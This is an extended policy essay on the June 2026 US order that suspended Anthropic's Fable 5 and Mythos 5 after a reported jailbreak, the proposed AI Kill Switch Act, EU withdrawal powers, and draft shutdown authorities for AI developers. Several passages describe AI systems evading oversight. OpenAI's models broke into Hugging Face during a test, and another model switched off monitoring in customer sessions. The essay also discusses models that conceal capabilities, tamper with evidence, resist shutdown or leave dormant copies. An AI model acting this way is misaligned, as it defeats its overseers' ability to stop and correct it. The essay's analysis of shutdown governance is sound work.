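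Accounts of what happened on Friday differ, and everyone who gave them had a reason to blame the other side. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. Digital Today describes three calls with about six senior officials, in which Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making the wrong decision. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. A similar source told Fortune (2026) that nobody had mentioned such a threat before.

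The models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could access the models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone, and Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

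Lutnick seems to have intended the export restriction to take the models offline. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official recalls that Amodei called Lutnick back when he realised the models would have to come offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Officials were therefore using the restriction as a shutdown order.

### What evidence each side had

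The government gave several reasons. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports a concern that China could copy Mythos. These reasons call for different remedies. A better filter can block a jailbreak, but it doesn't keep the model from a customer with ties to China or harden a government network.

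David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly defended the order. He claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a last resort.

Officials also described their evidence differently. Digital Today reports that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When pressed on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). Neither account includes any results.

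Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. By 30 June Anthropic had checked other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

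Anthropic chose these tests and was losing money while the models were offline. But it named the models, so anyone with access to them and to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. That makes the comparison better evidence than an official's assurance.

The government's best argument was that a more serious jailbreak might follow. Anthropic had predicted that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, so a wider jailbreak of Fable 5 could have released something new. But this was already true before the release, when officials had a chance to object. Anthropic claims they explicitly approved the release, while one source close to the company told Axios only that they had not objected.

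The case for withdrawing a model is weaker if attackers could do the same harm with other models. Suppose, for illustration, that withdrawing Fable 5 costs its users $20m a day, or $360m over 18 days, and that a serious jailbreak would lead to $10bn of harm if the model stayed online. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the chance of a serious jailbreak is above 3.6%. But if attackers could do 95% of the harm with models that are still on sale, withdrawal prevents only $500m of harm, and the chance would have to be above 72%.

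If two days were enough to establish whether the danger was real, a two-day pause would waste only $40m on a false alarm. Even if a confirmed danger then kept the model offline for the full 18 days, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.4% and 22%. The government therefore had a much better case for a short pause than for an order with no end date.

### The legal basis

The government did not publish the letter, so early reports had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed to powers over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Lutnick had in fact relied on two other provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

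- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department inform a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries.

The second provision is a poor fit for the order. It concerns a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the order covered every foreigner in the world, including people with no role in military intelligence, such as a law firm's staff in Canada. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but they know of no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide on those grounds.

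It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user receives answers but not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

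The department would probably reply that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on a huge number of Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a model's answers one.

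The order had its strongest legal basis where it applied to Anthropic employees who handled the weights directly. But Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. This part of the order was therefore also the most likely to delay a repair.

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, citing "existential" harm to its business. The government lifted the order a week later, which removed the company's most urgent reason for suing.

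### A trigger that nobody had written

Before 12 June, no rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be for the government to act against Anthropic. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. The order expressly avoided compulsory licensing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because, it said, every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

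Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can discover them.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on ease of use, because it needed little more than a plain request. The overall rating will therefore depend heavily on how the scale combines its scores. If it simply adds them up, it could rate a jailbreak as fairly serious because it is easy to use, even though it adds almost no danger when what it produces is freely available elsewhere. Some of the companies drafting the scale are also developers that would have to withdraw models under it, so a government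 should test their thresholds before adopting them.

### Review and restart

An emergency order based on thin evidence can be reasonable if somebody else reviews it soon afterwards, but the June order did not require such a review. Kessler told Congress that letters of this kind do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review applications for export licences. The order also had no expiry date and, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, was to last until the bureau revised or rescinded it in another letter.

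On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence, the criteria for restoring access, and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Principals normally settle such questions before delegating a power, but here members of Congress had to ask them six days after an official had used it.

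Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the permission covered more than 100 American institutions. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees but did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who was using the models, because officials could check a list of institutions but not hundreds of millions of consumers.

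Fable 5 could not return until Anthropic had trained a new filter with the government's help. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) quotes him as explaining that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which engineers have no way to test.

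Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These may be good ideas, and the company was already doing some of this work, but none of them was needed to block Amazon's technique. A company that loses sales every day its model is offline will agree to a lot to get it back. When one official orders the stop, judges the repair and has published no conditions for a restart, outsiders cannot tell whether the official allowed the restart because the company had fixed the safety problem or because it had made other concessions.

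### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is considering a more explicit power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the text Lieu published, which is dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100m worth of computing power to develop, if their operators sell or offer access to others and earned at least $500m from the technology in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

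Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all or some of its users, and shut it down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would have to consider graduated measures for a credible risk, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the operations that depend on it to an older version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

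The emergency power has a stricter trigger than a credible risk. The secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has already occurred, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Neither of them has a veto. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one;
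2. unintended conduct by the model that causes at least ten deaths or $100m of economic damage;
3. concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The secretary then verifies compliance and reports to Congress.

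The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

A company that breaks an order could face a penalty of up to $20m a day, compared with $2m a day for other violations. The higher figure is about 15 times the daily revenue from the technology for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, but about a seventh of a day's revenue for one that earns $50bn a year. The largest developers could therefore afford to ignore an order for some time, at least until a court became involved.

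The bill improves on the June order by naming triggers and giving the company a right of appeal. But it sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart. The fourth trigger is also very broad. A programming agent that switches off a safety check to finish its task may be pursuing an unintended goal, and this probably happens often without doing any harm. The proportionality requirement would then be the main limit on what the secretary could order.

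### Structured testing and the two incidents

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face and the June order. The bill's text fits neither case well. OpenAI revealed its models' role on 21 July, eight days after the date on the draft, so the drafters probably did not have the break-in in mind.

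All four triggers exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is reasonable because testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and they might stop looking for it if every success could lead to a shutdown order. But tests can also affect outside systems, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber capabilities.

The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the models left the isolated computers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing" and that the models were still working on the test when they attacked. The government has the better argument about the attack itself, since the victim had not agreed to take part in any test. Its argument would be much weaker for the preceding weeks, when the models were misusing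 OpenAI's own server and stopping them would have done the most good.

The bill would be even less likely to cover the jailbreak of Fable 5. Nobody has reported any deaths or large losses from it. The model did what a user had asked, so it was not really hiding from its developer or pursuing its own goal. The researchers could also say they were testing it. If the secretary had wanted to withdraw Fable 5, the Commerce Department would probably have had to use the same export law again.

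### Arguments over the bill

The sponsors' strongest point is that no American law requires developers to be able to shut their models down. They cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. As they describe it, the poll was about whether companies should have an off switch, which is less controversial than when a government official may use it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that companies with good controls will earn customers' trust and therefore grow faster.

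Critics can cite the events of June as evidence that officials might misuse the power. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, and Amazon's warning was real. But one person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary process.

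The bill would reduce this danger but not remove it. An official with a grudge would have to identify an incident, explain it to Congress and defend it in court. But all three officials involved serve under the same president, and a model could be offline for weeks before a judge ruled. Rejecting the bill would not protect companies much either, because the government has already shown that it can use export law, which has fewer safeguards.

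The bill could also give false reassurance. FindLaw asks how anyone would know if a model had become very good at concealing its abilities. The penalties also have a gap, because a company that corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the act. A company whose off switch failed in an emergency could argue that it had a month to repair the switch. No company can recall model weights that other people have already downloaded.

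The objection that the bill would slow innovation is weaker. Only companies with large revenues would have to comply, and they already need a way to take a model offline for their own reasons. Unpredictable orders would do more damage than a requirement to build an off switch. More than a hundred technology and security executives complained in June that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

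The official record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July. It appears to have gone no further by December 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### The European Union's slower procedure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the act calls this a request, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for not complying.

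The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of the work beforehand:

1. It can demand documents and information from the provider. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a risk.
2. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access, including to source code.
3. It may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.
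4. The Commission can then request a measure.

The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on withdrawal has no such condition, and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law's general principle of proportionality should stop the Commission from treating withdrawal as the easier option.

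The act does not set a timetable. Under Article 94, the Commission must normally give a company at least ten working days to present its case before acting. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. If the Commission had followed the ordinary procedure from 12 June, Anthropic's ten working days would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return. A full evaluation would probably take much longer.

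This pace is sensible for a model whose risks grow gradually, but too slow for an attack in progress. The urgent route is faster in principle, but it depends on the Commission already having evidence. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### Information and authority

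The US states of California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents but do not let officials take a model offline. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Both states can seek penalties from companies that fail to report.

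California's law handles testing better. The incidents it covers include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes such deception only if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Deception during a test of hacking skills would not be excluded, because the test is designed for another purpose. Similar wording in the federal bill would protect testers without excusing everything that happens during a test.

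| Arrangement | Where the information comes from | Who can order a withdrawal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of June 2026 | Amazon's report, the government's assessments and Anthropic | The commerce secretary | None required, though a customer sued |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, within 15 days of learning of an incident | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | The secretary within five days of a petition, and a federal court |
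| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The company, independent scientists and the AI Office's evaluations | The European Commission | A hearing, normally beforehand, and the EU's courts |
| California and New York | The company | Nobody under these laws | Not applicable |

In each arrangement the developer knows most about its model and usually wants to keep it running. Like the dam operator reporting to a distant manager, an AI company has a reason to slant its reports when one could lead to a product's withdrawal. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that reported a covered incident would give the secretary the grounds for an order against it, so its lawyers would want to define incidents narrowly and use all 15 days. California's law creates less of this pressure because a report cannot lead directly to a shutdown, but the state can do little with what it learns.

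A government that can test models itself depends less on such reports. CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The officials who made the decision on 12 June could have asked them to run Amazon's prompts on a few older models as well, to find out whether attackers could do the same things without Fable 5.

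## Writing a conditional shutdown authority for AI

The commerce secretary's order of June 2026 cut off everyone's access to two models, although the government's main evidence was a way to bypass one model's safeguards. A developer can usually act more narrowly. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures a company could take against a model already in use, from blocking one customer to cutting the power. It recommends that companies prepare the milder measures so that staff can act as a precaution without first having to justify a full shutdown. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), includes these measures as one layer in a wider system of defences that relies on preset thresholds and continuous monitoring.

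Few of these ideas have become rules. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None gave a complete account of when operation may resume. Leading developers' frameworks also give an engineer on duty little to act on. Perez says none of them provides for halting a model that is already running, but this is slightly too strong, since Google DeepMind's 2025 framework mentioned pausing a deployment and OpenAI has its separate 30-minute rule for tests.

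Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. That figure is likely too high for AI failures in general, because the database probably leaves out many systems that people stopped before they did harm. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of incident. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and AI agents, the technical means was mostly missing. A written authority would therefore help most with deepfakes, fraud and risk scores, since vehicles, robots and agents first need a working off switch.

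### From blocking a user to halting training

| Measure | How easily the company can reverse it | Who depends on the service | Why it fails for published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Easily, by restoring their accounts | The blocked customers and people who use their products | Anyone with a copy of the model needs no account |
| Disable a tool, such as web browsing | Easily | Customers whose software relies on that tool | People running a copy can connect their own tools |
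| Roll back to an older version | Fairly easily, though some customers must adapt their software twice | All users, who get a weaker model | The newer version stays on every computer that downloaded it |
| Stop serving the model | Quickly in technical terms, but customers may have left | All users, including hospitals and other safety-critical ones | Other companies can go on hosting it |
| Halt training | Usually from the last saved copy, with some work lost | Mostly the developer itself | Other people can train a published model further |

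A company can combine these measures, for instance by keeping outside auditors connected after cutting off everyone else. *Deployment Corrections* also includes destroying the model. Nobody can undo that, so the authority to do it should be as restricted as the authority to release a model.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, cloud companies could still limit the model's use by refusing to host it if it is dangerous. Most large-scale AI services run on these companies' computers. However, the companies could not stop someone from running a published or stolen copy on private hardware. A developer that plans to publish its weights should therefore treat publication as irreversible.

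### Proposals for who may act

O'Brien, Ee and Williams did not recommend how a company should divide the authority to take these measures. They did suggest settling who decides if the leaders are unavailable, and they pointed to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on a production line can pull to stop the line.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, applied the same idea to an imagined US government project to build AI that equals or exceeds people at every mental task:

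1. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, may order an immediate halt to a training run.
2. One designated contact carries out the order. Senior staff take turns in this role and have no dealings with the model during their turn, so that it cannot talk them out of stopping it.
3. The person who ordered the halt might have an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. A credible threat would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours.
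4. The president may also order a halt, through the same contact.
5. If nobody resolves the matter lower down, the board decides whether to resume.

Keeping the contact away from the model is a good precaution with little drawback, because the contact does not have to judge the evidence. Relying on a single contact is riskier. If that person is unreachable 5% of the time, one order in twenty fails. Adding a second contact who is unreachable just as often, but independently, reduces that to one in 400. The proposal also requires approval from more senior people the longer a pause lasts. If a pause lapsed without that approval, a dangerous run could restart because an executive was asleep and missed a call.

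*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends handling accidents with circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly. If a model is hostile, meaning that it works against its controllers, the paper recommends that people escalate deliberately, with more senior approval at each step, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. An engineer looking at an alert may not know which kind of incident it is. The first stop therefore has to suit both, and it should not reset automatically until someone has ruled out a hostile model.

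China's emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. A Chinese standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests what developers could do in each phase. Before an emergency, they would set capability thresholds and test models against them. During one, they would suspend all access to a critically dangerous model, including access for their own staff. Afterwards, they would investigate without assigning blame and rehearse past incidents. Suspending internal access matters because a model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the company's July incident. The paper is mainly about the first two phases, so it helps more with recognising an emergency than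 with deciding who may act in one.

### A draft authority for an on-call safety officer

The authority below is an original illustration, with invented figures, and no developer has adopted it.

| Part | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Holder and deputies | The safety officer on duty. A deputy takes over if the officer has not acknowledged an alert after five minutes, and a second deputy after ten. None of them reports to a team that builds or sells the model. |
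| Trigger | The model has used a system or password without permission, has interfered with monitoring or with an order to stop, or is giving users substantial help with a mass-casualty attack. |
| Evidence standard | For a test or training run, any sign of a trigger that the officer cannot rule out within 15 minutes. For a public service, a probability of danger above the threshold set in advance for each measure. Records that the model could have altered may support a stop but may not clear an alert. |
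| Permitted measures | The mildest measure likely to contain the danger, up to withdrawing the model and halting its training. The officer may not delete the model or its records. |
| Time limit | 12 hours for withdrawing a public service and 72 hours for halting a test or training run. |
| Default | If nobody acknowledges an alert within 15 minutes, tests and training stop automatically and public services switch to the previous model. If nobody has reviewed a stop by the time limit, tests and training stay stopped, and a withdrawn service returns on the previous model, unless that model may share the danger. |
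| Notification | The chief executive and the affected teams, immediately. Hospitals and other safety-critical customers before the change, if a few minutes' delay is safe. Public authorities, as the law requires. |
| Restart authority | Any two of three reviewers, one of them from outside the company. They must answer within four hours for a public service and 24 hours for anything else. Neither the chief executive nor the officer who ordered the stop may be a reviewer. |
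| Protection from reprisal | The company may not penalise an honest stop, even a mistaken one. For two years it must justify any demotion or dismissal of the officer to the outside reviewer. |
| Later review | Within two weeks, reviewers assess the decision on what the officer could see at the time. They also check a sample of the alerts that officers cleared. |

### An ambiguous alert at night

At 02:10 a monitor reports that an agent in a cybersecurity test has logged in to a server outside the test area. A file on the test machine records that an engineer approved the connection, but the agent can write to that machine, so the file may not clear the alert. The engineer is not answering the phone, and at 02:25 the officer halts the test.

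If the engineer wakes at eight and confirms the approval, the company has lost a few hours of one test, and the officer still made the right decision. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June might have accepted the file as an innocent explanation.

*Deployment Corrections* contains a similar fictional case. Starting at one in the morning, a model secretly replaces other customers' requests with its own to gain computing power. An automatic limit soon cuts off most users, but the security team does not finish its analysis until five. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down. The delay comes from working out the cause, not from a lack of authority. An officer under the draft would not need to know the cause before acting.

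### A false alarm on a model that hospitals use

In the same story, a small group of essential users keep their access after the automatic limit cuts off everyone else, and the model continues to interfere with about 15% of their requests. Exempting hospitals from a stop can therefore leave them relying on a model that has gone wrong. Switching them to an older model is better if the older one is sound. The fictional company is not sure its earlier models are sound, and refuses to bring them back until it has tested them.

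Suppose a monitor reports that a public model is helping someone design a dangerous virus, and 9% of such alerts are real. Withdrawing the model would cost $50m, mostly at hospitals that use it to sort urgent cases. Rolling back to the previous model would cost $2m, and missing a real danger would cost $200m. An action is justified when the chance of danger exceeds C/(C + H), where C is the cost of the action and H is the cost of missing a real danger. That threshold is 20% for withdrawal and about 1% for a rollback. The officer should therefore roll the model back, provided the older one could not give the same help.

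The alert turns out to come from a hospital laboratory doing legitimate work, and the reviewers restore the newer model three hours later. The hospitals have a worse morning than usual but keep the service. Keeping it depends on preparation. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want contracts to require safety-critical customers to have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A contract cannot guarantee human staff, because a hospital may no longer employ anyone who can do the work without the model.

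### An unreachable chief executive

At 06:00 the officer finds that a newly released model has been switching off monitoring in some customers' sessions. The company plans to announce its largest contract at noon. The chief executive is on a nine-hour flight and cannot be reached, and the head of sales is certain that the chief executive would want to wait.

The officer has to notify the chief executive but does not need permission. The head of sales is only guessing what the chief executive wants, and the order to stop pumping seawater at Fukushima rested on a similar guess about an absent leader. The officer switches every customer to the previous model, which has shown no sign of the behaviour. When the chief executive lands and asks for the new model back, two reviewers still have to agree.

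The draft is weakest after the incident. A chief executive who cannot overrule the reviewers today may be able to replace them next month, or raise the thresholds so that the next officer has less reason to act. The board should have to approve any such change, and no change should apply to a stop already in progress. But a board that badly wants the contract could still approve the change. Perez would put part of the arrangement into law, with a duty to maintain the ability to stop a system, public emergency powers over the computing infrastructure, and access for outside evaluators to the evidence.

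### Where the older cases stop helping

Stopping a model is usually far easier to undo than using a nuclear weapon, so most of the reasons for restricting launch authority to a few people do not apply, and a safety officer should be able to withdraw a model. Those reasons start to apply as the measures get larger. Gruetzemacher's most severe category includes shutting down power supplies to contain an AI system, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Such a shutdown would require the highest political authority and very strong evidence. A safety officer should not be able to turn off a region's electricity.

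The pressure gauge on an oil platform can mislead a manager, but it has no aims of its own. Perez points out that a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a capable agent may work out how people would stop it and act to prevent this. It could also corrupt the evidence they would use. The draft therefore treats alterable records as grounds for stopping but never for carrying on. This rule has a weakness, because a model could plant suspicious records to get itself stopped or to make its overseers tire of alarms. Perez cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that a system in training can learn to seek interruptions as well as avoid them. Monitoring equipment that the model cannot write to is the better protection.

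AI services also depend on one another, as the platforms around Piper Alpha did. An agent may use one company's model, another's cloud computers and a third's passwords, so stopping it in one place may leave it running elsewhere. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself, and that lifting containment before dealing with them would bring back the original danger. A reviewer deciding whether to restart a model therefore has to know where else it has been.

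The other difference is that a shutdown could put an AI developer behind its rivals, whereas a reactor's owner loses money but not its competitive position. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that a pause by one developer would mostly change who leads. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of leading developers wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

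This is a weak objection to a short stop. If the nearest rival is six months behind and gains a day for every day lost, a full 72-hour stop uses up less than 2% of the lead. Twenty such stops in a year would use up a third of the lead, which is another reason to review stops quickly.

A pause of months needs other developers to join in. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until it was safe to resume. Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that an American court might treat such a formal agreement as an illegal restriction of output, whatever its purpose. A company that stops on its own runs little legal risk. A law requiring all developers to stop would largely remove the risk of acting together, but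 Felstead sees no sign of one. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said that development should slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

Governments would also have to watch for cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the later a country secretly resumed work, the less time it would need to reach the level at which development had been frozen. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals in which countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding one. That would spread the right to stop development widely, but a country that had fallen behind could use its key to hold the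 others back.

### Central release, shared stops

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technician halt a run but require a supermajority of the board to approve a model's move to its next stage, such as internal use or wider access to data. Before the board decides, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. As with restarting an industrial plant, one person rarely knows enough to approve a release.

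Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse the right to stop a project, and suggests that staff instead request a pause, which a compliance or risk team quickly approves or rejects. This protects better against sabotage but is too slow if a danger develops within minutes. Honest mistakes are probably more common than sabotage. If a project has 500 technical staff and each orders one needless halt every ten years, it stops about once a week. Halts of an hour each would take up 0.6% of the year, but if each took three days to review, the project would lose 150 days. It can therefore give many people the right to stop work only if someone is always available to review their decisions.

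A right that everyone has may go unused. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at Davis station, near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, people walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. A developer should let all its technical staff order a halt, but it also needs one named officer on every shift with a duty to order it.

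Under central approval, the board that approves a release may be the part of the organisation under most pressure to sell. Technicians could halt the model afterwards, but not if the company has published the weights. Staff who object to a planned release therefore need a way to challenge it beforehand. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the US nuclear regulator, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews technical disagreements. In the AI project, a representative could speak for an anonymous objector.
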